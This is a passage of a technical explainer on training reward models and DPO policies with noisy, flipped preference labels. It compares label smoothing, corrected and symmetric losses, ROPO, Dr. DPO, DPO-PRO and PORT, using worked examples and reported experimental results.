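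### One pair, four answers

Suppose that 80% of error-free judgements would favour response A over response B. The true reward gap is then $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. With a flip rate of 20%, the expected share of recorded labels that favour A is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

The ordinary loss fits the 68% as it stands, which gives a gap of 0.75.

Smoothing counts each label as 0.8 of a vote for the response it names and 0.2 of a vote for the other. A gets $68 \times 0.8 + 32 \times 0.2 = 60.8$ votes out of 100, and the fitted gap is 0.44. Smoothing therefore moves the votes further toward an even split, in the same direction as the flips.

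The corrected loss counts each label as 1.33 votes for the response marked as preferred and *minus* 0.33 for the other. A gets $68 \times 1.33 - 32 \times 0.33 = 80$ votes, so the fitted gap is the true 1.39. The noisy likelihood instead fits the preference $p$ that would produce the observed share, $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.68$, which also gives $p = 0.80$.

### When the size of the gap matters

All four losses rank A above B. The same is true of any two responses that annotators compare often enough, as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. The better response then keeps its majority, and every loss ranks the majority's choice higher. The ordinary loss is therefore fine for a developer who only wants to know which of the two is better.

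Training a policy is different, because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of A over B by $\exp(g/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the true gap multiplies them by about a million, the ordinary fit by about 1,900 and the smoothed fit by about 80. If every gap shrank by the same factor, lowering $\beta$ would make up for it. But flips squeeze large gaps much harder than small ones. These are the gaps that each loss fits at a flip rate of 20%, given unlimited labels:

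| True gap | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss or noisy likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 4 |
| No limit | 1.39 | 0.75 | No limit |

A reward model trained with the ordinary loss gives a catastrophic response barely less reward than a clearly mediocre one. This matters when a developer adds rewards together, such as a helpfulness score and a safety score, or accepts slightly lower reward on many prompts to avoid much lower reward on a few.

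The squeezing can even reverse the order of two responses that are never compared directly. Suppose response A is 4 points better than D, and annotators compare A only with D. Response B is 3 points better than D, but they compare B only with C, which lies halfway between B and D. They also compare C with D. The ordinary loss puts A 1.32 points above D. It puts B 0.80 above C and C 0.80 above D, so B ends up 1.6 above D and ranks ahead of A. More data does not fix this. Smoothing also ranks B above A, while the corrected loss and the noisy likelihood both rank A first. Real reward models constantly rank responses that nobody has compared, though it is hard to say how often flips cause such reversals in practice.

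### Smoothing and correction pull in opposite directions

For the logistic loss, $\ell(-g) = \ell(g) + g$. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(g) = \ell(g) + \varepsilon g, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(g) = \ell(g) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,g$$

Smoothing and correction both add a term to the ordinary loss that is linear in the reward gap. As the gap grows, this term raises the loss under smoothing and lowers it under correction.

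The slopes of these lines show up directly in training. Each step moves the model toward the response that the label names, in proportion to a weight. Smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the ordinary DPO weight, $\sigma(-g)$, and correction adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, as Chowdhury and colleagues prove. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weights are:

| Model's gap in favour of the label | Ordinary | Smoothed | Corrected | Noisy likelihood |
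|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

Under smoothing, the weight reaches zero at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, here 1.39, and is negative beyond it. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes the model as stopping at a fixed distance from the reference model and being pulled back if it overshoots. Under correction, the weight never falls below 0.33, however large the gap. The corrected loss gives more weight to every label, including the wrong ones, and helps on average only because right labels outnumber wrong ones.

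The weight for the noisy likelihood, in the last column, has the same formula as the one for smoothing, except that $\varepsilon$ is replaced by the probability that *this particular* label is a flip, given the model's current scores. When a label contradicts the model by 4 points, that probability is 93%, and the label has almost no influence, whereas the other losses give such labels the most influence. If the model is confidently wrong, the noisy likelihood therefore gives little weight to the labels that could correct it, which is a danger early in training. It also isn't convex.

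Chowdhury and colleagues consider the noisy likelihood but drop it because its value is biased, meaning its average over flips doesn't equal the clean loss. This isn't a strong objection, because what matters is the location of the minimum, which is the true gap when $\varepsilon$ is correct. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, where they call the noisy likelihood forward correction and the corrected loss backward correction.

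### What the flips still cost

Correcting the loss does not bring back the information that the flips destroyed. Chowdhury and colleagues put a number on the cost for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. With $n$ pairs, the error in the estimated weights is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

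Here $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps that can occur. It is tiny if some gaps are very large, because a comparison with a near-certain outcome gives little information about the size of the gap. The shortfall in true reward relative to the best policy has the same form, multiplied by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ measures coverage and is large if good policies vary their responses in ways that the starting policy rarely does.

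To reach the same guarantee as with clean labels, the number of pairs must grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$:

| Flip rate | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

This factor also determines how many labels it takes to detect which response is better, so the extra labels are needed because of the flips, not because the correction is inefficient.

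The theorem compares the corrected loss on noisy labels with the ordinary loss on clean ones. It does not bound the ordinary loss on noisy labels, so it does not prove that correcting the loss is better than leaving it uncorrected. For neural networks, the bound also has an extra term that does not shrink as the amount of data grows.

Natarajan and colleagues had proved a bound for classifiers with the same factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and their experiments show how poorly the corrected loss can work on small datasets when many labels are flipped. On a dataset of 270 heart patients, a classifier trained with the corrected loss was right for 83% of patients when 20% of the labels were flipped. With 40% flipped, its accuracy fell to 57%, while always guessing the larger class gives 56%. On four of their six datasets, with 263 to 1,000 examples each, accuracy at the 40% flip rate was either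 less than two percentage points above that of always guessing the larger class or below it. By the table above, 1,000 examples at this flip rate are equivalent to about 40 clean ones.

### The first tests on language models

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on two tasks. In the controlled task, GPT-2 Large continued IMDb movie reviews from their first 20 tokens, and the goal was a positive review. A sentiment classifier provided the gold reward, from 0 to 1. The model wrote four continuations for each opening, which make six pairs. The researchers kept only pairs whose gold rewards differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of them for training, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. They set the flip rate in the losses to its true value.

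In one set of runs they trained the policy directly, with the DPO losses. In another they trained a reward model with each loss and then ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against it. These are the mean gold rewards of the reviews that the final policies wrote:

| Training | Clean labels | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
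| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The standard deviations that go with these means are almost exactly what they would be if every review scored either 0 or 1. So the means are roughly the shares of reviews that were positive, and the ordinary DPO policy still wrote a negative review about 12% of the time.

The corrected loss appears to work reliably in DPO, since it scored 0.99 at all five checkpoints. The difference between ordinary and smoothed DPO is less certain. Smoothed DPO stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout, while ordinary DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps, fell well below smoothed DPO to 0.72 after 400, and rose to 0.88 after 600.

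This task also suits the corrected loss unusually well. Every pair has a clear winner, every flip is random, and the gold reward is capped at 1, so a policy can hardly overdo positive sentiment. The corrected loss pushes the policy harder than the ordinary loss on every pair, which does no harm here. A useful control would be ordinary DPO with a lower $\beta$, which also lets the policy move further from the reference model. If that also reached 0.99, the stronger push would explain the result, not the correction.

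The second task used real labels from the HH-RLHF dialogues, with no added flips. Their true flip rate is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates of 0.1 to 0.4 in the corrected loss and got the best test accuracy with 0.1. They then measured how often each policy's answers beat the annotators' preferred answers, and how much training improved this win rate. Llama-2-13b-chat judged the GPT-2 policies, and GPT-4 judged the larger ones.

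| Policy | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

Label smoothing (cDPO) did worse than plain DPO with both models. The comparison is a little unfair because cDPO used 0.1, the value that worked best for rDPO, instead of a value tuned for cDPO. Plain DPO has no such parameter, so part of rDPO's lead may come from picking the best of four values.

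The best value for HH-RLHF, 0.1, is well below the 25% of labels that careful relabellers reverse, probably because many of those reversals are close calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends 0.05 to 0.2 for real annotation, which includes the HH-RLHF value.

### Why smoothing helps reward models and hurts DPO

Smoothing raised the PPO result from 0.78 to 0.87, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues had also found that a smoothed loss for the reward model improved on ordinary RLHF with noisy labels. These gains are surprising if smoothing's target is further from the truth than the ordinary loss's.

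Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) offer one explanation in *To Smooth or Not?*. They treat smoothing and correction as a single method with one dial. Let $s$ be the share of each vote that goes to the response the label does *not* name. Smoothing sets $s = \varepsilon$, the ordinary loss sets $s = 0$, and correction sets $s = -\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Some smoothing often helps even with clean labels, because it keeps a model from becoming overconfident. If the best setting for clean labels is $s^*$, then the best setting for labels with flip rate $\varepsilon$ is

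$$s = \frac{s^* - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Random flips act as label smoothing, so the higher the flip rate, the less smoothing should be added. If the best setting on clean labels is $s^* = 0.1$, then the best setting is about 0.06 at a flip rate of 5%, zero at 10%, and negative above 10%. In experiments on small tabular datasets, Wei and colleagues saw the best setting move from positive to negative as they added noise.

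But in the PPO runs, smoothing and correction both beat the ordinary loss at the same flip rate of 40%. The formula does not fully explain this, because the two methods adjust the loss in opposite directions and so should not both help. It describes what happens with unlimited labels for every pair, and leaves out that a network can memorize individual wrong labels when it has only a few labels per pair.

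Lukasik and colleagues show that smoothing reduces this memorization. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones. Without smoothing, the network reproduced the wrong label on 18% of the mislabelled training images and predicted the true class on 40%. With a smoothing parameter of 0.2, it reproduced the wrong label on 8% and predicted the true class on 53%. In a simple linear model, smoothing just shrinks the weights toward zero, much like the penalties on large weights long used against overfitting.

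On new images, with the parameter set to 0.1 for every method, accuracy was 57.1% for the ordinary loss, 60.7% for smoothing, 61.3% for the noisy likelihood and 53.9% for the corrected loss. The corrected loss overtook the ordinary one at much higher settings, and the two loss corrections reached the best accuracy overall. The corrected loss was also the most overconfident. At a setting of 0.2, its confidence was off by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with 16 for smoothing and 11 for the ordinary loss.

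(These numbers don't carry over directly to preferences. With 100 classes, the wrong labels scatter over 99 alternatives and none of them comes near the true class. In a preference pair they all land on the same one.)

Memorization explains how smoothing can help, but smoothing probably hurts DPO because it shrinks the reward gap, which in DPO is the policy's movement away from the reference model. In the IMDb experiment the clean labels always marked the better review, so after 40% flips the ordinary loss is minimized at a preference of 60%, a gap of 0.41. The smoothed loss is minimized at 52%, a gap of 0.08, about a fifth as large. A separate reward model only has to score good reviews above bad ones. PPO then determines how far the policy moves, and implementations commonly rescale the rewards or the quantities computed from them, so a small gap matters less than a wrong order.

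If PPO ran until it reached the optimum for a fixed $\beta$ without any rescaling, the shrunken rewards would constrain it just as much. This explanation therefore depends on training details, and tuning $\beta$ separately for each loss would test it. Smoothing a DPO loss has largely the same effect as strengthening its KL penalty, so the explanation agrees with Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding that a stronger KL penalty in DPO generally fails to protect against flips.

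More recent comparisons support correction less than they appear to. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports human ratings on MT-Bench of 8.17 for rDPO, 7.80 for cDPO and 7.56 for the untrained model. However, the "rDPO" in its appendix is a different method, which minimizes the worst case over a range of label probabilities, and the paper gives no result for ordinary DPO. By its reward model's scores, rDPO beat cDPO on three of four combinations of model and benchmark and trailed it on the fourth.

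Smoothing is a reasonable choice for a separate reward model that trains long enough to memorize its labels. There is little reason to use it in DPO, at least without retuning $\beta$. The evidence for the corrected loss in DPO comes mainly from experiments by the researchers who proposed it, which used small models and, in the clearest test, artificial flips. The noisy likelihood deserves more attention than it has had, because it has the same target as the corrected loss and did better in the image experiments at low settings.

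### How the corrected loss breaks down

The bonus in the corrected loss has no upper limit. For a pair that appears in the data once, as most do, the loss with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is about −3.3 at a gap of 10 and −33 at a gap of 100. The ordinary loss also falls as the gap grows, but its gradient shrinks toward zero once the model agrees with the label, whereas the corrected loss keeps falling at a nearly constant rate.

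Its guarantee relies on contrary labels to limit the gap. For a pair with several labels, the loss has a minimum only if the minority's share is larger than $\varepsilon$. With five labels and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a 3–2 split gives a preference of 67%, but a 4–1 split sends the gap to infinity. In practice, labels on similar pairs limit the gap, because a network cannot move every gap independently. This protection weakens the longer a large network trains on the same data. The IMDb runs made fewer than two passes through the data, which may be one reason they stayed stable. Two remedies are to stop early or to drop the bonus once the gap passes some limit. Wei and colleagues also suggest starting with the ordinary loss and switching to the negative setting later, since networks tend to learn the clean and easy examples first.

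A flip rate that is set too high does similar damage even with unlimited labels. In the worked example, where 68% of labels favoured A, the corrected loss fits these gaps:

| Assumed flip rate (true rate 20%) | Fitted preference for A | Fitted gap (true gap 1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 73% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 32% or more | 100% | No limit |

If the assumed flip rate is too low, some of the distortion remains, but the result is still no worse than with the ordinary loss. Guessing too high can ruin the reward, starting with the easy pairs, where the true gap is large. For example, if the annotators of HH-RLHF flipped 10% of labels at random and a developer assumed a rate of 25%, the share that relabellers reverse, the loss would have no minimum for any pair with a true gap above 1.5.

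Natarajan and colleagues reported that their method was fairly robust to a wrong flip rate. When they misstated the rate by 10 to 40 percentage points on their six datasets, accuracy mostly stayed close to what it was with the true rate. But accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, which a wrong rate tends not to change, so their test provides little evidence about how a wrong rate affects the gap's size. For the same reason, held-out accuracy is an insensitive measure for choosing $\varepsilon$.

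As the flip rate approaches one half, the corrected loss becomes noisier and more sensitive to errors in the estimated rate. If the estimate is 10% but may be off by 5 points either way, the slope of the bonus, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, is between 0.06 and 0.21, so the error matters little. With the same uncertainty around an estimate of 40%, the slope is between 1.2 and 4.5. For a pair with gap $g$, random flips give the corrected loss a standard deviation of $|g|\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.67 times the gap at a flip rate of 20%, 2.4 times at 40% and 25 times at 49%. The fixed variance bound that Chowdhury and colleagues note applies to the loss before it is divided by $1-2\varepsilon$. Skipping the division doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal along with the noise.

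It is therefore better to set $\varepsilon$ at the low end of the plausible range and, if the flip rate is 40%, to spend the money on new labels. None of the three losses removes systematic errors. If most annotators wrongly prefer padded answers, a reward model trained with the corrected loss will reward padding more strongly than one trained with the ordinary loss.

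## Changing the loss when the flip rate is unknown

The corrected loss depends on an estimate of the flip rate, and an estimate that is too high can ruin the learned reward. Several other losses do not include the flip rate. Most of them reduce the influence of labels that contradict what the model has already learned, but they usually distort the size of the reward gap.

### Symmetric losses

As before, $g$ is the model's reward gap in favour of the response that the label names. A loss is *symmetric* if its values at opposite gaps always add up to the same constant:

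$$\ell(g) + \ell(-g) = K$$

The simplest symmetric loss is the error count, which is 0 when the model ranks the pair as labelled and 1 when it doesn't. It has no useful gradient, so researchers train with smoother versions such as the sigmoid loss, $\ell(g) = \sigma(-g)$, which falls from 1 to 0 as the gap grows. The ordinary logistic loss isn't symmetric, because its values for the two possible labels sum to 1.4 at a gap of 0 and 4.0 at a gap of 4.

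Now flip each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The average loss on a pair becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\big(K - \ell(g)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) + \varepsilon K$$

For a symmetric loss, the expected loss on labels flipped at rate $\varepsilon$ is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number (as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2) and shifted by a constant. A reward model that beats another on clean labels therefore also beats it on average on flipped ones, so the best reward model stays the same, even when no available model can fit the true reward. Putting a symmetric loss into the formula for the corrected loss returns the same loss, rescaled and shifted, so finding the best model doesn't require knowing $\varepsilon$.

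A symmetric loss does not recover the size of the reward gap $g$. If a share $p$ of error-free judgements favour response A, the average loss is $(2p-1)\,\ell(g)$ plus a constant. With the sigmoid loss, this is lowest at an infinite gap whenever $p$ exceeds 1/2, whether 51% or 99% of judges prefer A. In DPO, an infinite gap means the policy never writes the losing response. On a question of taste that splits judges 55 to 45, training to convergence would therefore reduce the probability of the minority's choice to zero.

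### SymPO

In SymPO (symmetric preference optimization), Nishimori and colleagues replace DPO's logistic loss with either the sigmoid loss or the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at a gap of −1 to 0 at a gap of 1. They argue that the reward doesn't need to capture the size of the gap, because ranking all responses correctly is enough to improve the policy.

The proof is short. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a weight $w(y) = \exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$, and these weights average 1 under the reference policy. Writing $r^*$ for the true reward, the improvement is therefore

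$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(w, r^*)$$

If the learned reward ranks responses correctly, $w$ rises with $r^*$, and the covariance is positive.

Improving on the reference policy is a weak guarantee, though, and it doesn't favour symmetric losses over the logistic loss. When the flip rate is below one half, the better response still wins most of its comparisons, so the paper's theorem on which losses preserve the ranking also covers the logistic loss. The theory also assumes unlimited data in which any two responses can be compared. If SymPO beats DPO in practice, it is probably because real data are finite and networks memorize wrong labels.

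Their first experiment fits this explanation. A small network learned to say which of two handwritten digits is larger, from 100 passes over 10,000 pairs, which leaves plenty of opportunity to memorize. Its accuracy on new pairs was:

| Loss | Symmetric | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | No | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged, $1-g$ | Yes | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
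| Sigmoid | Yes | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | Yes | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The unhinged loss has the same guarantee against flips as the sigmoid and ramp losses, but it does about as badly as the logistic loss when 20% of labels are flipped. Its gradient is the same at every gap, so a wrong label keeps affecting the model however strongly the two disagree. The sigmoid and ramp losses flatten once a label clearly contradicts the model, and this flatness seems to matter more than the symmetry.

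The gains were smaller on language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' responses with reference responses. With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss won 60.7% of comparisons and DPO won 55.5%. With no added flips, the figures were 63.3% and 60.3%, so more than half of the lead was present without added noise. The original labels may already have been noisy, or the sigmoid loss may help for some unrelated reason. The corrected loss was given the true flip rate but stayed within half a point of DPO at every noise level, on both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. This counts against the more favourable results in the paper that proposed it.

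The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), claims only "competitive or higher performance" compared with other robust methods when noise is high.

### The annotator who always prefers GPT-4

SymPO also relies on the lemma that turns label-dependent flips into uniform ones at the average rate. Its noise model requires the flip rate to stay below one half both when the first response is better and when the second is. The motivating example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, violates this requirement because the annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5's response is better. The average flip rate can still look harmless, since it is only 20% if GPT-4's response is better in 80% of pairs.

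To see why it isn't, let the flip rate differ from pair to pair. The steps of the proof above then give an average noisy loss of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1-2\varepsilon(x,y_1,y_2)\big)\,\ell(g)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

where $g$ is now the gap in favour of the truly better response. Each pair has its own multiplier. It is 1 where GPT-4 did better and −1 where GPT-3.5 did better, so on the second group training pushes the reward *away* from the right answer. The reward model learns to put GPT-4's way of writing first every time, and is wrong on one pair in five.

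If the flip rate varies but stays below one half on every pair, all the multipliers in the formula are positive, and a model flexible enough to rank every pair correctly is still optimal. Extra mistakes on long or closely matched pairs are therefore tolerable, at least with unlimited data. The result no longer holds if annotators like padding so much that they usually pick the padded answer when the concise one is better, because the flip rate on those pairs is then above one half. Nishimori and colleagues leave flips that depend on the particular responses to future work.

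### ROPO and the weight of suspicious labels

The weight that DPO gives to a pair, $\sigma(-g)$, is also the probability, under the model's current scores, that a judge would have chosen the other response. DPO therefore gives the most weight to the labels that look most wrong under those scores. This is useful early in training, when disagreements between the model and the labels are mostly the model's mistakes. Later, more of them come from wrong labels. Suppose the model scores the better response 4 points higher in every pair, and 10% of the labels are flipped. Each right label has a weight of about 0.02 and each wrong one about 0.98, so the wrong labels receive 86% of the total weight.

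*ROPO* replaces this with a weight that peaks near a gap of zero and declines on both sides:

$$w = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-g)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(g)\big)$$

A larger $\alpha$ suppresses contradictory labels more strongly. With $\alpha = 14$, the value in its main experiments, the weights compare as follows:

| Model's gap in favour of the label | DPO | Sigmoid loss | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
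| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

Up to scale, the loss with this gradient is the DPO loss plus $\alpha$ times the sigmoid loss. SymPO came a year after ROPO, and its objective with the sigmoid loss is ROPO's loss without the DPO term.

Keeping some of the DPO loss stops the gap from growing without limit, and *ROPO* mentions protecting minority views as one reason to keep it. ROPO's loss still makes most gaps too large, whereas the ordinary loss makes large gaps too small. In the earlier example, 80% of error-free judgements favour A, so the true gap is 1.39, and annotators flip 20% of the labels. Given unlimited labels, ROPO's loss fits a gap of 2.8, about twice the true gap, and without any flips it would fit 3.8.

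The full ROPO method also discards suspicious pairs and generates new ones, and its headline results include both steps. An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback tests the loss alone, using GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. With 40% of labels flipped, the policy trained with only the ROPO loss won 86.3% of comparisons, and the DPO policy won 82.7%. With no added flips, they won 89.2% and 90.6%. This apparent 1.4-point deficit is uncertain because the 90.6% is the published score of a DPO model that another team trained.

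### Dr. DPO and the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization means training for the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present their method, Dr. DPO, as an example. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(g)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

where $\beta'$ is a new setting, separate from the KL coefficient $\beta$. The label "worst case" is misleading here. The formula they start from picks the distribution that *maximizes* the likelihood of the labels, which is the most favourable one. Compared with DPO, each pair's weight gains a factor proportional to $\sigma(g)^{1/\beta'}$, which is tiny when the label contradicts the model. In their toy example, with one well-fitted pair and one flipped pair, the factors are 2.0 and 0.0. A true worst case would put all the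 weight on the flipped pair.

When some labels are wrong, it makes sense to use the favourable distribution, because the pairs that a model fits worst are often the mislabelled ones. Worst-case training suits a different problem, in which the labels are right but future users differ from the people who labelled the data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second problem and discusses preferences that vary by region and change over time. *TPO* (2026) allows for shifts between groups, between prompts and in the preferences themselves.

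At the default setting, $\beta' = 1$, the Dr. DPO loss is $-\log \mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)]$. Since $\sigma(g) = 1 - \sigma(-g)$, minimizing this over the whole dataset is the same as minimizing the sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO and SymPO therefore have the same objective, derived by different arguments, and differ in training mainly in their step sizes. With $\beta'$ above 1 and unlimited labels, every gap that Dr. DPO fits is $\beta'/(\beta'-1)$ times the gap that DPO would fit. Lowering the KL coefficient in plain DPO would have the same effect on the policy, so in that range any protection against flipped labels must come from how Dr. DPO handles finite data.

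Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare the policy's replies with the ones annotators preferred. When they flipped 40% of the labels, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Worse labels should not improve a policy, and Dr. DPO's accuracy in predicting held-out labels did fall, from 66% to 59%, so the win rates may be imprecise. At 40% flips, the KL divergence from the reference policy was 8.0 for the Dr. DPO policy and 8.3 for the DPO policy, so Dr. DPO's advantage did not come from moving further from the reference.

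### DPO-PRO

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use a real worst case but limit it to the labels. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a *soft label* $q$ for each pair, such as the share of judges who prefer the first response. An imaginary adversary may shift $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, always against the model's current ranking, and $\rho$ sets the adversary's strength. With $g$ as the gap in favour of the first response, the loss works out to

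$$q\,\ell(g) + (1-q)\,\ell(-g) + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|g|$$

apart from a cap that keeps the shifted probability between 0 and 1. The last term penalizes any gap, and most of all when judges are split. At $\rho = 0.1$, a pair that 90% of judges agree on is fitted as if 81% did, and a pair with a soft label between 35% and 65% gets no gap at all. If each pair has only one yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears, and DPO-PRO is plain DPO.

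Like label smoothing, DPO-PRO shrinks the gaps that random flips have already shrunk, so it is unlikely to restore them. Kim and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback are consistent with this. They corrupted the soft labels by mixing each with its opposite. At a noise level of 30%, a soft label of 90% becomes 66%. At 60% it becomes 42%, so the labels favour the worse response. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO had a higher win rate against the dataset's preferred answers than all three DPO-PRO versions, both with no noise and at 30%. DPO-PRO led only at 60%, where its best version won 29.0% of the time and DPO won 27.0%. Learning less from the labels does less damage when most of them are wrong, but it doesn't help someone whose labels are mostly right.

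### The cost on clean data

A second task in the same paper provides the most striking evidence that robustness has a drawback. ARMMAN, a nonprofit, sends health messages to mothers by phone, and its staff can also make a limited number of live calls each week. A language model reads a goal, such as prioritizing young, low-income mothers, and writes a reward function that determines who gets the calls. In a simulation, GPT-4o-mini compares the resulting allocation of calls with the one produced by a reward function from the dataset. Each method's score is the percentage of these comparisons it won, and does not measure anyone's health.

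With no added noise, plain DPO scored 55.0, Dr. DPO 40.0 and DPO-PRO 35.3. At 30% noise the order reversed: plain DPO scored 45.0, Dr. DPO 54.8 and DPO-PRO 63.9. DPO-PRO was therefore about 20 points below plain DPO without added noise and about 19 points above it at 30% noise. But DPO-PRO's own score rose by about 29 points when the labels got worse, which robustness alone cannot explain.

DPO-PRO's large disadvantage without added noise did not reappear when the same team repeated the task with a smaller model. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) replaced the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with Phi-3-mini. At the same $\rho$ and without added noise, DPO-PRO scored 17.7 and DPO 15.4. When the team scored the allocations with a human-designed reward function, every version of DPO-PRO beat DPO even without added noise, and all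 the methods, including DPO, did better after noise was added. They suggest that the original labels, which came from a language model, were already so unreliable that extra noise kept the policy from fitting accidental patterns.

The table shows leads over plain DPO in the tests with language models, in percentage points of win rate. DPO-PRO uses $\rho = 0.1$ throughout. All the Dr. DPO rows except the HH-RLHF one come from the two DPO-PRO papers.

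| Method and test | No added noise | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid loss, UltraFeedback | +3.0 | +5.2 (40%) |
| ROPO's loss alone, UltraFeedback | −1.4 | +3.7 (40%) |
| Dr. DPO, HH-RLHF | +2.3 | +12.7 (40%) |
| Dr. DPO, UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +2.7 (30%) |
| Dr. DPO, public health, Llama 3 | −15.0 | +9.8 (30%) |
| Dr. DPO, public health, Phi-3-mini | +0.5 | −1.7 (30%) |
| DPO-PRO, UltraFeedback | −3.4 | −2.7 (30%) |
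| DPO-PRO, public health, Llama 3 | −19.7 | +18.9 (30%) |
| DPO-PRO, public health, Phi-3-mini | +2.3 | +0.5 (30%) |

Outside the Llama 3 runs, robust losses reduce performance by at most 3.4 points when no noise is added, and several methods improve it. Real labels already contain mistakes, however, so these experiments probably understate how much a robust loss would reduce performance on entirely correct labels.

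### Weighting tokens, and giving up pairs

All these losses treat a response as a unit. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, weight each token separately. They reason that a response which wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital may still be right that Sydney is its largest city. PORT ranks all the tokens in a batch by their probability under the policy. It then compares the token at each position $t$ of the preferred response with the token at the same position of the rejected one, and multiplies that position's contribution to the reward gap by

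$$w_t = \gamma\,\exp\!\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big)$$

where $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the two tokens' percentile ranks, from 0 to 1. A rejected token that is much more probable than its preferred counterpart counts as a sign of a wrong label and lowers the weight. (The paper's overview figure prints the exponent without the minus sign, which would have the opposite effect.)

On HH-RLHF, a safety classifier accepted 56%, 55% and 53% of PORT's responses at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, compared with 45%, 42% and 38% of DPO's. The differences are large, but the explanation for them is weak. The fortieth token of one response has no particular connection to the fortieth token of another. With the chosen settings, $\rho = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, the weights can only range from 1.1 to 2.0, so no token counts for less than it does in DPO. The typical weight of about 1.5 also has much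 the same effect as raising $\beta$ by half. A DPO run with that higher $\beta$ would show how much of the gain comes from weighting tokens differently.

Zhu and colleagues point out a gap in the theory behind PORT. Under uniform flips, their guarantee of a less biased gradient requires the flip rate to exceed the average DPO weight, which is 1/2 at the start of training. The guarantee therefore fails early on and applies only once the model separates most clean pairs, when wrong labels dominate the gradient.

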